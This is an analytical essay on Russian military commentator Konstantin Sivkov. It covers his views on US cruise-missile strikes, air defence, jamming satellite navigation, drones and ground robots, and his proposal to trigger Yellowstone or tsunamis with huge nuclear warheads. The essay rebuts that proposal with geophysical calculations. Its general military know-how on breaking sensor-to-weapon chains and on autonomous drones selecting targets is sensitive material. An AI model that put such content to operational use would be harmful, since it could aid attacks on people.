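# Konstantin Sivkov on combat robots, autonomous weapons and future war

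## Who Konstantin Sivkov is and how he describes the American threat

Konstantin Valentinovich Sivkov is a Russian military analyst and former Soviet naval officer who later did research for the General Staff and holds a doctorate in military sciences. From 2012 he wrote columns for the defence weekly *Voenno-promyshlennyi kurier* ("Military-Industrial Courier", or VPK), and the Russian press still quotes him often. Much of his commentary concerns how the United States could fight Russia with long-range precision weapons, and how Russia might respond with air defence, jamming, combat robots and drones or, as a last resort, threaten nuclear strikes on the Yellowstone volcano and the San Andreas Fault.

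Two short biographies, BRIQ's *Konstantin Sivkov* and the database entry *Sivkov Konstantin Valentinovich*, describe almost the same career, possibly because they draw on the same source. The database lists Sivkov as a "suspect", so it is not a sympathetic source. He graduated from the Popov naval radio-electronics school in 1976, served in the Soviet Navy until 1985 and finished the Naval Academy's command faculty in 1987, then lectured on the management of naval forces. He completed the main course of the General Staff's academy in 1992 and defended his doctorate in 1996. From 1995 to 2007 he worked at the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Research, and from 2013 to March 2015 he was president of the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, a Russian think tank. BRIQ also calls him a retired admiral, but neither the database nor his 2018 VPK bylines give him that rank, so it is safer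 to leave it out.

Sivkov is deputy president for information policy at the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN). He was already signing his columns with that title in April 2018, and Lenta.ru's *Доктор военных наук рассказал о заслуге России в борьбе с Западом* (September 2026) still used it.

VPK had appeared weekly since August 2003, under the logo of an association of military-industrial companies. Its contents give a fair idea of who read it, though circulation figures would be firmer evidence. The issue for 17–23 April 2018 carried an article by Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and an interview with a member of the parliamentary defence committee, alongside news of exercises and weapons orders. *Problems of Repelling a Massive Missile Strike and Western Aggression* took its figures for NATO air power from a Sivkov column in VPK.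 Shamanov, Kulakov and colleagues wrote that article for RARAN's journal, and its lead author sat in the State Duma. So Sivkov had readers inside the defence establishment. But his columns were not state policy, and his comments to newspapers were even less so. His last General Staff post ended in 2007, and the state sets out its policy on the use of force in its own documents, above all the military doctrine.

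### How much a machine decides for itself

Russian military writers use the word "robot" loosely. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, collected their definitions from 1983 onwards. The most useful sorting comes from a round table that the newspaper *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* published in 2016, which divided combat robots into generations by how much they depend on a person:

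- A remotely controlled machine does what an operator tells it over a radio link or a cable. If the link fails, it is largely useless.
- A semi-autonomous machine handles some tasks alone, such as following a route, and leaves the rest to the operator.
- An autonomous machine works without an operator. The round table thought this would take self-learning software, along with better navigation, visual identification and power supply.

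In arms-control debates, "autonomous weapon" now usually means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. If a person must approve each attack, the arrangement is called "human in the loop". A vehicle that drives itself does not necessarily fire by itself, but Russian articles on "robotization" (equipping forces with uncrewed machines of any kind) do not always distinguish between the two abilities.

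A 2019 article in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought* sorted robots by their software. Programmed robots follow fixed instructions, adaptive ones adjust to a set of situations known in advance, and intelligent ones organize their own actions in real combat while a human watches and perhaps makes the larger decisions. The same article defined a robot as a system with artificial intelligence that functions independently of a human. Taken literally, that definition excludes most of what the Russian army then called robots. The article's lead author, P. A. Dul'nev, wrote with V. V. Korablin in another 2019 piece, summarized by Thomas, that only a human working by remote control was trusted with the decision to open fire. Even Unikum, a control system that could run ten robots at once, assign their roles and search for targets, left the attack to an operator.

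### From sensor to weapon

Network-centric warfare is the idea that a force fights better when its sensors, commanders and weapons share one data network. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability* gives the Russian military definition, which includes the same three parts and attributes the improvement to faster command and a common picture of the battle.

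In practice, a drone, radar or satellite detects and locates an object. The network carries the report to a command post, where an officer, helped by software, decides what the object is and which weapon can reach it in time. The order and coordinates then go to that weapon, which may belong to a different unit many kilometres away. If it is a guided missile, it often steers by satellite navigation for most of its flight. Afterwards, a sensor checks the result.

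If one link is missing, the others are of little use. McDermott (2011), in *Russian Perspective on Network-Centric Warfare*, describes a 2009 Russian exercise in which General Vladimir Boldyrev found a target while watching a drone's picture on a screen, then learned that there was no means of striking it because nothing connected the drone to a weapon. That year's exercises were part of a reform that McDermott reads as an attempt to acquire network-centric capability. The chief of the General Staff promised the new command system by 2015, but McDermott expected the change to take ten to twenty years. Equipping a single brigade required 3,000 radio stations and 4,000 computers, at a cost of 8 billion rubles.

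An enemy can break the chain at several points. Russian officers quoted by McDermott (2022), in *Electronic Warfare in Contemporary Russian Military Thought*, list the aims of electronic warfare as degrading the enemy's command and control, disrupting the enemy's intelligence gathering and use of weapons, and protecting one's own control. Jamming a radar blinds the sensor. Jamming a data link delays the report until the target has moved, and jamming satellite navigation sends the missile off course even if every earlier step worked. Losing satellites is worse because they watch, relay messages and supply positions.

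Sivkov worked through the timing in a column headed "Global Strike: Slowly and Sadly", in VPK for 24–30 April 2018. His example is an air defence trying to stop a cruise missile, but the chain is the same. A missile flying about 50 metres up stays below the horizon of a ground radar until it is 25–30 kilometres away, which leaves the defence two to five minutes. A command system without automation needs two to four minutes to assign the target, and the missile battery then needs time to react, so the defence barely has time to fire. An airborne radar such as the Russian A-50 sees the same missile 200–250 kilometres out, which gives the same interceptors 14 to 18 minutes, enough for one or two salvoes. His figures are consistent with each other and imply a speed of roughly 850 kilometres an hour, about right for a subsonic cruise missile.

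Behind this lies a theory that he took from his teacher, the naval scientist Eduard Shevelev, to whom he devoted another article in the same issue, "Ahead of the 'Terminator'". Soviet analysts in the early 1980s estimated the strength of a force by giving each unit a combat potential and adding the potentials up. They then multiplied the sum by a coefficient for the quality of command:

*P = k (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)*, with *k* between 0 and 1.

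An ideal command system (*k* = 1) used the units' full capability, and a real one used only part of it. Sivkov objects that this could not explain the many cases in which a formally weaker side routed a stronger one with few losses. Shevelev treated the whole force, including its communications and supporting services, as one "combat system" with properties that none of its parts has, much as people don't rate a tank by adding up its gun, sights and radio. He called one of these properties the system's intellect, meaning its ability to respond sensibly to what happens to it. That ability lies partly in the communications and data-processing centres, so a gifted commander cannot supply it alone.

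This is a persuasive reason to attack an enemy's connections before his tanks. Sivkov goes much further, and credits Shevelev with showing that a "superintellect" inevitably arises in any organizational or technical system from the moment it is created. The article is a tribute to a dead teacher and does not demonstrate this claim. "Intellect" here is a property of organizations, including staffs, and the theory goes back to the 1980s, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast about present-day AI.

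### What he thinks America can do

Sivkov gave a detailed estimate of the threat from Prompt Global Strike, an American plan to hit any point on earth with a non-nuclear weapon in under an hour, in an analysis for the online newspaper *Svobodnaya Pressa*. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported his analysis in English in *With 4,000 US Cruise Missiles Pointed at Russia, How Will Moscow Respond?* on 11 May 2016.

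He first asks which weapons could do it. Ballistic missiles are fast enough, arriving in 30 to 40 minutes, but Russia's early-warning system might register a group launch as a nuclear attack, and Russia might respond as if it were one. Arms-control treaties also count these missiles the same way whether their warheads are nuclear or conventional, so each conventional missile leaves the Americans with one fewer nuclear missile. The hypersonic X-51A had not done well in tests. That leaves subsonic cruise missiles like the Tomahawk. Sivkov credits the US Navy with 2,500–3,000 of these at any one time and the bomber force with another 1,200, for a total of 3,700–4,200.

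Sivkov's count is rough. Twelve missiles on each of the 35 attack submarines he lists come to 420, and his theoretical maximum of 1,000 for submarines is possible only if the four converted Ohio-class boats are included, although Sputnik reports him as saying that the conversion programme was closed. Still, his estimate was more restrained than one from the arms industry. Pavel Sozinov, chief designer at Almaz-Antey, which sells air defences against such missiles, had warned of up to 7,000 missiles by 2016, some 5,000 of them from submarines, according to The Moscow Times' *7000 US Cruise Missiles Pose Dominant Threat to the Modern World* (2014).

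Sivkov thought the first strike could knock out 1,000 important sites if 2,500–3,000 strike aircraft joined it. He thought it could destroy 80–90 percent of Russia's nuclear arsenal if Russia stayed passive.

That last figure is alarming, but it depends on an attack that Sivkov considered extremely unlikely. He reasoned that the Americans would need two months or more to move ships and aircraft into place, in full view, and would start only after relations had broken down badly. According to computer simulation, the strike would last four to six hours, but Russia's leaders would grasp its scale within 20 to 30 minutes and could order a nuclear response with most of their forces intact. His argument therefore relies on deterrence, and it holds only as long as Washington believes that Moscow would answer conventional missiles with nuclear ones. Russian doctrine partly supports him. As Shamanov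 and colleagues summarize it, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatens to destroy the state.

Sivkov worried more about small strikes. Forces already in the area could launch a few dozen missiles without a build-up, and the missiles could fly in low and undetected. He estimated that they could wreck one or two large facilities or kill a political leader. But he expected the Americans to use such strikes against countries that cannot hit back and have no strong protector, which does not describe Russia.

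### The lesson he drew from Syria

Two years later Sivkov examined a real strike in "Global Strike: Slowly and Sadly". On the night of 13–14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France had fired more than a hundred missiles at Syria. The Russian defence ministry announced that old Soviet-made systems had shot down 71 of 103. Sivkov accepted that number, guessed that only 10 to 15 missiles had reached their targets, and called the result a crushing American defeat.

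He explains that the missiles arrived in small groups over about an hour and a half, so the defenders could deal with them one after another, and that no jamming covered them. He adds that Russian advisers had trained the Syrian crews well and that an A-50 may have helped, though he admits that open sources have no evidence of it. He puts the most emphasis on the weapons' reliance on satellite navigation. The Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM missile fly most of their route on signals from NAVSTAR, the American satellite system better known as GPS, and the GBU-38 guided bomb also depends on it. Only the British Storm Shadow compares the ground below with a stored map. He argues that disrupting the signal must make the other weapons drift off course.

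Much of this is disputed. The Pentagon maintained that no missile had been shot down, as VPK had reported the week before. The Russian ministry's breakdown, in that same issue, lists only 7 of 30 missiles as intercepted around the research sites at Barzeh and Jaramani, so 23 got past the air defence there alone. Sivkov's total of 10 or 15 hits therefore depends on jamming having diverted many of the missiles that were not shot down. His evidence is the light damage and an analogy with the American strike on Syria's Shayrat airbase in 2017, where by his account more than half the missiles strayed. He allows that poor American training could also explain the misses at Shayrat, and Evgeny Satanovsky, writing in the earlier issue, had attributed them to technical faults.

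The argument about speed is stronger, and it holds even if the Pentagon's count is right. To get through a competent air defence, missiles need cover from jamming aircraft. Those aircraft come within reach of enemy fighters and long-range batteries, so they need protection too, and the quick strike becomes a full air offensive. Sivkov had reached the same conclusion in 2016 by looking at ships and stockpiles.

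He was equally doubtful that missiles could win a war by themselves. Russian theorists had long written of "sixth-generation" warfare. McDermott (2021) explains in *Russia's Entry to Sixth-Generation Warfare* that its highest form is "non-contact" combat at long range. Sivkov writes in his column that no contactless method will achieve a war's political aims without forces able to fight on the ground.

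According to Shamanov and colleagues, Sivkov's 2019 column "Heavenly Bastions" estimated that an American and allied air group would have up to 2,500 aircraft, made up of 600 drones, 1,500 helicopters and 1,300 combat planes, and would fire up to 2,000 cruise missiles at once. The aircraft figures add up to 3,400, so either Sivkov or those citing him made a mistake.

Sivkov's recommendations for Russia follow from the weaknesses he saw in the American chain. He wanted airborne radar to gain time, well-drilled air-defence crews, jamming of satellite navigation, and an army that can still fight on the ground. None of these requires Russia to match the United States missile for missile, and Russian writers call this kind of cheaper, different response "asymmetric". In the Shevelev article he also called for a "methodological leap" in military science, because he thought the old method of adding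 up units could not produce new ways of fighting. His view of the adversary has since shifted. In comments that Lenta.ru reported in September 2026, he described the war in Ukraine as a fight to defeat the West, but he also said that Washington was at odds with London and needed Moscow's help against the British.

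## Combat robots, autonomous weapons and drones in Sivkov's commentary

In 2018 Sivkov proposed countering American missiles with radar aircraft, trained crews and jamming. By October 2026 Ukraine was sending hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night, and Sivkov was praising drones as a defence against the Ukrainian drones. He was speaking on the radio station of the tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, and several outlets summarized the interview on 16 and 17 October.

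The reported remarks are about air defence. They don't cover ground robots, whether a machine may decide to fire, or AI in command, so Sivkov's views on those questions cannot be determined from them. He may have set them out in a column. Thomas cites a 2017 interview and a 2020 article on robots from VPK, but both are by Sivkov's colleague Oleg Falichev and are not evidence of Sivkov's own views.

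### One drone in nine hundred

According to Vesti's *Эксперт: эффективность ПВО России - 99,9%* (2026), Sivkov said that air defence had destroyed 902 drones over Russia on the night before 14 October and that one had got through, to a data centre in the Saratov region. He put its effectiveness at 99.9 percent and said that no other country had matched this. By comparison, he said, when Iran was attacking with 500 drones a day in the spring, half of them got past American defences and reached their targets. Lenta.ru reported him as saying that Russian air defence was three times as effective as American.

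The percentage is correct, since 902 out of 903 is 99.9 percent, but "three times" is wrong because 99.9 percent is about twice 50 percent. Comparing the shares that got through doesn't give three either, as it would make the Russian defence about 500 times better. Vesti wrote only that Russian defences were several times more effective. The error could be Sivkov's or an editor's.

The count itself is harder to check because Sivkov, as quoted, did not say where it came from. A defender also has more reason to announce the drones it shot down than the ones it missed. If ten drones had got through that night instead of one, the rate would be 98.9 percent, and if a hundred had, it would be 90 percent. Even 90 percent is well above the American figure, so undercounting alone does not refute his claim.

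The comparison is the weaker part of Sivkov's argument, because he set one night that he chose against part of the spring. He is not quoted giving a source for the Iranian numbers, or explaining what the drones were aimed at and how much defended airspace they had to cross. Without this information, his claim that Russia handles drones better than America is unsupported.

Other headlines from those weeks were less reassuring. On 16 October Lenta.ru also reported that Donald Trump had criticized Volodymyr Zelensky after strikes on Russian oil refineries. On 10 September it had headlines about a Ukrainian attack on Novy Urengoy, 3,200 kilometres from Ukraine, and about uncrewed boats that had injured people in Sochi, including children. Air defence isn't responsible for stopping boats, but they are part of the same threat. The figure for 14 October can still be right, because a defence can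 stop nearly everything and still let serious damage through. Sivkov partly explained why when he said that Ukraine launches 900 drones at once in the hope of getting at least one to a target.

His own numbers suggest that this works. Suppose the defence stops each drone with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 900 gets through is then

1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59.

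Even if the 99.9 percent interception rate is accurate, the chance that at least one drone gets through is about 0.80 in an attack of 1,600, the number he gave for the day of the parliamentary elections. The real chance is probably higher, because crews run out of ready missiles and the chance of stopping each drone falls as the volley grows.

Everyone who passed the claim on had some stake in it. Sivkov holds an information policy post at RARAN, an academy devoted to rockets and artillery. Vesti belongs to the state broadcaster, and Life.ru, which ran the same interview, receives money from the ministry for digital development and communications.

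Other Russians sounded less satisfied. Vladimir Popov, a major general and military pilot, argued in an interview with the nationalist newspaper Zavtra, *«Систему ПВО необходимо расширять и количественно, и качественно»* (2026), that Russia must expand and improve its air defence. His interviewer, Evgeny Danilov, said that a year earlier drones had mostly struck border regions and the front line, but now they were reaching central Russia. Danilov partly blamed the military reforms of 2011, which had cut experienced specialists. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in June that the situation with drone attacks changes every two or three months, according to BFM.ru's *Белоусов: ИИ активно внедряется в ПВО* (2026). If so, one successful night in October is weak evidence of how air defence will perform even the following winter.

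### Cheap interceptors and a faster network

In an interview summarized by Life.ru in *«Эффективность — 99,9%»* (2026), Sivkov singled out the Yolka, an interceptor drone that costs less than an anti-aircraft missile. He also described a reusable uncrewed "fighter" that can hit several targets in the air and return to base.

This is a change of emphasis from 2018. Sivkov did not present it as a change of mind, and it may not be one, because the attacker is different. In 2016 he estimated that the United States had 3,700–4,200 cruise missiles in total. In 2026 he put the number of drones Ukraine sent in one day at 1,600. A defender who fires an expensive missile at each drone will run short of money or missiles, even if every shot hits. Sivkov, as reported, gave no prices, so the size of the saving is unknown.

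He had also expected the Americans to keep small, sudden strikes for countries that could not hit back. Ukraine's attacks do not disprove that forecast, which was only about the United States, but they show that nuclear weapons have not deterred a much weaker neighbour from hitting Russian territory night after night. His 2016 scenario of an American strike did not allow for this. Ukraine is also using the kind of "asymmetric" answer that Russian writers had thought of as their own.

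Some ground robots also carry interceptor drones. StateWatch (2026), a Kyiv think tank, describes the Impuls-PVO in *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси*, its survey of Russian ground robots in the war. The robot carries Yolka interceptors and its own radar, so it can in principle detect a drone and launch an interceptor at it. The Impuls-PVO was experimental, and StateWatch knew of no other model of its kind.

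Sivkov also had hopes for Rassvet, a Russian satellite network that he compared to Starlink. According to Life.ru, he stressed that it is more for communication than reconnaissance and that it will shorten the time between detecting a target and responding. He used the same reasoning in his 2018 column, which said that assigning a target without automation takes two to four minutes.

Those minutes matter less against slow drones. A cruise missile flying at 850 kilometres an hour covers roughly 28 to 57 kilometres in that time, while a propeller-driven drone at 180 kilometres an hour, a fairly typical speed, covers 6 to 12 kilometres. Against hundreds of drones, defenders are likely to run out of interceptors before they run out of time. A better network would still help, for instance by keeping two crews from firing at the same drone.

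A stronger argument for Rassvet, which Sivkov is not reported as making, is that it would end Russian ground robots' dependence on Starlink, which belongs to an American company. According to internal Russian army documents cited by StateWatch, Starlink gives these robots a good, stable link. Rassvet would not end that dependence soon. Life.ru reports that the number of Rassvet satellites could approach 900 by 2035, so most of the benefit Sivkov describes is still a forecast.

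The 2018 column is also the closest Sivkov comes to discussing AI in command. Software that assigned targets in seconds would be an obvious improvement, but that doesn't mean he would let it give the order to fire. Belousov had said in June that the military was building AI into air defence, with results due by November, but in the reports of his October interview Sivkov credits drones and satellites, with no mention of AI.

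### Drones that steer by sight

Sivkov argued in 2018 for jamming satellite navigation, with one exception for the Storm Shadow, which can navigate by map matching. Eight years later, much cheaper weapons can also navigate by sensing the ground below them.

The best-known examples are Russian. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, told the Ukrainian press that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in putting neural networks on board drones. The Russian state outlet RT relayed the interview with some satisfaction in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026). Beskrestnov named two attack drones, the V2U and an upgraded Molniya, and said that such a drone recognizes landmarks through its camera, so it needs neither satellite signals nor a link to the ground. He said its operators do not have to give it a particular target and can tell it to look for a railway, follow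 the line until it finds a train and hit the locomotive.

A drone used like that is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because people choose only the area and the kind of target, and the drone selects the individual train. Beskrestnov added that Russian systems could recognize a soldier by the weapon in his hands, and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale.

His evidence comes from wrecked drones. Most of their data is encrypted, but the part he could open included the names of objects that the network had learned to recognize, such as tanks, cars and locomotives. This is good evidence of what Russia has trained the software to find, but much weaker evidence of how often the drones attack without an operator. Establishing that would take flight records or many observed attacks.

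Sivkov's inference that the V2U drone's neural networks are getting bigger looks doubtful. He based it on his claim that the drone's storage had grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes. But he also said that the drones run YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition program, on a small Jetson Nano computer, and a YOLOv5 network takes up a few hundred megabytes at most. Recorded video, or the stored terrain images that a drone needs to navigate by sight, would better explain the extra space.

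RT has an interest in reporting a Ukrainian official's admission that Russia is ahead. Beskrestnov's admission is more believable because it embarrasses his own side, but his warning also helps anyone who wants Kyiv to spend more on the technology.

Jamming does little against a drone that receives no signals, which matters for Sivkov's argument, but it still works on other drones. Beskrestnov expected Russia to jam its entire airspace soon, leaving Ukrainian drones unable to navigate. By that account, Sivkov's 2018 advice was sound and will remain so until Ukraine fields large numbers of drones that steer by sight. Some Russian military writers recognized the value of resistance to jamming early. A 2019 article in *Military Thought*, summarized by Thomas, put it first among the advantages of autonomous machines and did not discuss any drawbacks.

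The main drawback of autonomous drones is their limited judgement. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, said in November 2026 that AI could not yet replace an experienced operator in the search for camouflaged targets. As Life.ru reported in *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026), he thought that a neural network could recognize a military vehicle, but that a person could work out from indirect signs where one was hiding. As a drone designer, Kuzyakin may prefer the kind that needs a pilot. He and Beskrestnov can both be right, because a locomotive is large, runs on a visible track and is hard to conceal, which makes it about the easiest target for an autonomous drone.

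Sivkov's reported remarks do not make clear whether he would let a machine make that choice. The closest evidence is his praise for the uncrewed "fighter", but Life.ru does not explain whether a person approves each of its shots. Even if no one does, its targets are other drones, and someone could accept automatic fire against drones while still insisting on a human decision before a weapon kills people.

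### Robots on the ground

Other Russian military writers expected a great deal from ground robots in the years when Sivkov was writing for VPK. Thomas quotes a 2017 forecast from the *Army Journal* that robots would make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Two engineers wrote in 2019 that robots could help with up to half of all engineering work and cut casualties by 30 to 35 percent.

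The results have been much more modest. StateWatch identified 32 models of Russian ground robot and found at least 20 types in combat use in Ukraine and Russia's Kursk region. Some carry machine guns, grenade launchers or explosives, and others bring up supplies or evacuate the wounded. Nearly all of them have appeared since 2023. The heavy robots that the defence ministry showed off before the war are hardly used in the fighting. The Uran-9 lost contact with its operator 19 times during its trials in Syria. Its gun fired late and could not fire on the move, and StateWatch found no trace of the robot at the front. Volunteers ran tests of the more autonomous Marker in Donbas in 2023, and the military customer lost interest.

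The robots that replaced them are cheap. The chassis of a Kurier, the most common model, costs about a million rubles ($11,000), whereas the Uran-9 cost millions of dollars. Extras raise the price quickly, and a fully armed Impuls with jamming equipment costs 25 million rubles. AI raises it further because it needs better chips, extra cameras and sensors, and more power. Spending much on AI is hard to justify when a robot may last only a few trips in combat.

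StateWatch concluded that today's combat robots remain remotely controlled and that weak autonomy is holding back a real "war of robots". Their worst weakness is the radio link, which ordinary jamming can break. Jamming affects Russia's own robots in roughly the way Sivkov wanted it to affect American missiles. To counter it, builders have tried fibre-optic cable and relay stations, and in March 2026 a Moscow military school patented a neural-network control system that brings a robot back automatically when it loses the signal.

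The number of ground robots is also small. In April 2025 Belousov said that the troops had received several hundred in 2024 and would get ten times as many in 2025. A year later StateWatch still put production at hundreds a year, compared with tens of thousands of flying drones. If that is right, the plan fell well short. The 30 percent forecast looks equally far from being met by ground robots, though it may have come true if flying drones count as robots, as they do in Russian usage.

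StateWatch has an interest in making the industry look dangerous, because its survey also lists manufacturers that have escaped sanctions, and danger strengthens the case for sanctioning them. This makes its less alarming findings more convincing, such as the finding that ground robots carry only about 0.2 percent of supplies by volume.

This fits Sivkov's 2018 view that a war cannot be won without ground forces. Soldiers still hold the positions, but on some stretches of the front they depend on machines far more than the average suggests. Supply trucks are easy targets within 10 to 15 kilometres of the line on either side, where drones watch everything that moves. StateWatch reports that uncrewed vehicles bring Ukrainian forces around Pokrovsk about 90 percent of their supplies.

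## The proposal for nuclear strikes on Yellowstone and the San Andreas Fault

Sivkov's best-known proposal was meant to deter attacks on Russia, rather than make them less effective as jamming, trained crews and cheap interceptors do. In a VPK column of March 2015, he suggested that Russia build a few enormous nuclear weapons, which he believed could set off a volcanic eruption or a tsunami and destroy the United States. He returned to the idea in October 2018, calling for more warheads and predicting greater effects.

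English-speaking readers know the 2015 column mostly through a machine translation. *Russian analyst urges nuclear attack on Yellowstone National Park* (2015), a blog post, reproduces a long extract and a newspaper report. The newspaper report dates the column only to a Wednesday, but another blog was quoting it by Tuesday 31 March, so it most likely appeared on 25 March.

### The column of 2015

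Sivkov believed that NATO was moving towards Russia's borders and that Russia was in a worse position than half a century earlier, with a weaker economy, no Warsaw Pact, and no communism to serve as a "spiritual core". Since he thought Russia could not compete with NATO directly, he looked for an "asymmetric" weapon, one so destructive that Russia would need very few.

His main target was Yellowstone, a national park in the caldera (collapsed basin) of a very large volcano. Sivkov wrote that the volcano erupts about every 600,000 years, that it last erupted about that long ago, and that geologists thought it could explode at any moment. He concluded that a megaton-range explosion would be enough to set off an eruption, which would bury the whole country under metres or tens of metres of ash.

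He also named the San Andreas Fault as a target. The fault is the 1,300-kilometre boundary in California between the Pacific and North American plates, and he expected that a strong enough blast there would cause a huge tsunami. Another option was to explode three or four weapons deep in each ocean, along faults that he believed run parallel to the American coasts. He credited this idea to the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov and predicted waves of 400–500 metres that would travel more than 500 kilometres inland.

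Sivkov argued that Russia would suffer least because it is large and far from Yellowstone, and most of its people live far from the coast and well above sea level. He added that a similar strike on Russia would not set off a similar disaster, because much of Siberia rests on basalt several kilometres thick. But he also said that an eruption would be a catastrophe for civilization as a whole, and that the returning wave from an ocean explosion would flood Europe.

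The weapon was an extension of a real one. Sivkov put the Soviet test of 1961, the largest in history, at 58 megatons (the usual figure is 50) and said that a casing of uranium-238 would have raised it above 100. The Americans had considered such sizes too: Wellerstein (2021), in *The possibility of bigger bangs*, gives "very high" as the American jargon for yields over 50 megatons. Citing specialists at the Sarov nuclear centre and the engineer Igor Ostretsov, Sivkov claimed that a 100-megaton warhead could now weigh five to seven tons, light enough for a heavy missile, compared with the 16 tons he gave for the 1961 bomb. By his own figures, designers would have to get two to three times as much energy out of each ton as the full version of that bomb would have given, which is a large improvement to accept without a test.

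Sivkov wanted about a dozen of these weapons and thought Russia could have them within roughly ten years. Heavy missiles or a single Typhoon-class submarine could carry them, or ships disguised as civilian vessels could plant them on the seabed in advance.

### Forty or fifty warheads

*Expert: This Is the Nuclear Way to Destroy the U.S.A*, dated 24 October 2018, says the later column also appeared in VPK. RT's *US would be history if Russia nukes Yellowstone volcano with mega-bombs*, published the same day, called the column new, so it had probably come out that week. RT introduced Sivkov as president of the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, a post he had left in 2015.

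The targets were the same, and the yield was again more than 100 megatons. The number of warheads had grown to 40 or 50, on missiles or very long-range torpedoes, so that at least a few would get through however the war went. This is more sensible than a dozen because, as with Ukraine's drones, numbers make up for poor odds. If each warhead has a one in twenty chance of surviving an American first strike and then reaching its target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one arrives is 46 percent for 12 warheads and 87 to 92 percent for 40 to 50. Assuming independence overstates the 2015 plan's chances, though, because if one submarine carries all the warheads, they can all be lost with it.

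In 2015 Sivkov proposed the weapons to rule out a large-scale war. In 2018 he also expected them to bring Washington back to talks and make it give up sanctions. The story drew more attention because Donald Trump had just said that the United States would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and build up its arsenal.

### Could a bomb set off Yellowstone?

The US Geological Survey responded to the headlines on 26 November 2018, without naming Sivkov. USGS (2018) gave the plan "zero chance of working" and cited the magnitude 7.3 Hebgen Lake earthquake of 1959, which struck the edge of the park at a depth of about ten kilometres. The earthquake released more energy than a two-megaton bomb, right beside the magma, and changed the behaviour of some hot springs and geysers, but the volcano did not erupt. This comes close to refuting the claim that a megaton-class explosion would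 be enough to trigger an eruption.

It does not by itself dispose of a warhead fifty times as powerful. One megaton is 4.184 × 10¹⁵ joules, so

100 megatons ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ joules.

But most of the energy of an explosion above ground goes into the air, as USGS notes, whereas an earthquake releases its energy directly into the rock. To match the seismic energy of the 1959 Hebgen Lake earthquake, a 100-megaton blast would have to turn about 2 percent of its energy into seismic waves. Even fully buried nuclear tests often convert only around 1 percent, which for this bomb would be about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, half the earthquake's seismic energy. Sivkov specified a burst at ground level, which transfers more energy to the ground than one high in the air but less than a buried one.

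USGS also estimated how many great earthquakes Yellowstone has sat through. The figures come from average rates, since nobody recorded the individual events:

| Earthquakes | Average interval | Since the last lava flow, 70,000 years ago | Since the last caldera-forming eruption, 631,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, on the Hebgen Lake fault | several thousand years | a dozen or more | perhaps hundreds |
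| Magnitude 8, San Andreas Fault | about 200 years | about 350 | over 3,000 |
| Magnitude 9, Pacific Northwest | about 500 years | about 140 | over 1,200 |

The local earthquakes are the better evidence, because shaking from California or the coast weakens greatly before it reaches Wyoming. "Hundreds" seems high, though. Geologists have found at least three strong earthquakes on that fault in 15,000 years, and at that minimum rate there would have been about 126 since the last great eruption. This evidence doesn't rule out an earthquake starting an eruption when the volcano is ready for one.

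The stronger objection is that Yellowstone isn't ready to erupt. An eruption needs a large body of liquid magma under enough pressure to rise. According to the USGS, neither condition holds, and only 5 to 15 percent of the magma reservoir is liquid. A bomb would also be unlikely to trigger an eruption by blasting away the rock above the magma, because the crater would probably be some hundreds of metres deep, with kilometres of rock still below it.

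Russian scientists writing about the volcano, not Sivkov's plan, have also rejected the premise. The volcanologist Melekestsev (2019), in *Инверсия эволюционного развития кальдерного комплекса*, concluded that Yellowstone will have no super-eruption in the next hundreds to thousands of years, partly because its power has been declining for two million years. Syvorotkin, in *Существуют ли супервулканы?*, called the imminent explosion a myth that the media had invented and promoted.

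Sivkov's claim of tens of metres of ash everywhere is also far too high. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What Is a Supervolcano* gives the volume of material from the eruption two million years ago as 600 cubic miles, about 2,500 cubic kilometres, with ash reaching from North Dakota to southern California and Missouri. Spread evenly over the 48 contiguous states, all of it would make a layer about 30 centimetres thick. Places near the volcano would get much more, and even 30 centimetres would be ruinous for farming.

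### The tsunamis

The San Andreas Fault is poorly suited to starting a tsunami because its two sides slide past each other horizontally and, as Sivkov wrote, much of it is on land. California has also been through magnitude 8 earthquakes on this fault, which the USGS estimates occur every couple of centuries.

The ocean plan fails on energy. Take a wave 400 metres high and 20 kilometres from front to back, along only 1,000 kilometres of coast. The energy needed just to lift the water is

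E = ½ρgh²A ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ joules,

where ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height of the wave and A the area it covers. Four 100-megaton warheads release 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, about a tenth of that, and much of it would go into heat and steam. Sivkov hoped to make up the difference by cracking the thin ocean crust so that magma met water, but he gave no calculation, at least in the translated extract.

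The seismologist Diego Melgar has ruled out tsunami weapons. In RT's *Доцент Мелгар исключил возможность создания оружия, вызывающего цунами* (2026), he said that even the world's entire nuclear arsenal could not match the energy of a magnitude 9 earthquake. Sivkov's arsenal might, on paper, since its 40 warheads would total 4,000 megatons and USGS gives nearly 2,000 for the 2011 Japanese earthquake. But Melgar added that the tsunami from such an explosion would not be powerful. An earthquake of that size moves hundreds of kilometres of seabed at once, while a bomb pushes on one small patch. RT had reported Sivkov's claims in 2018 without asking any geologist.

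### Would the threat work?

Sivkov reasoned that Russia cannot match the West in numbers, so it should threaten total destruction with a few weapons. Assuming the weapons would do what he said, he expected the West to see that war had become irrational and negotiate.

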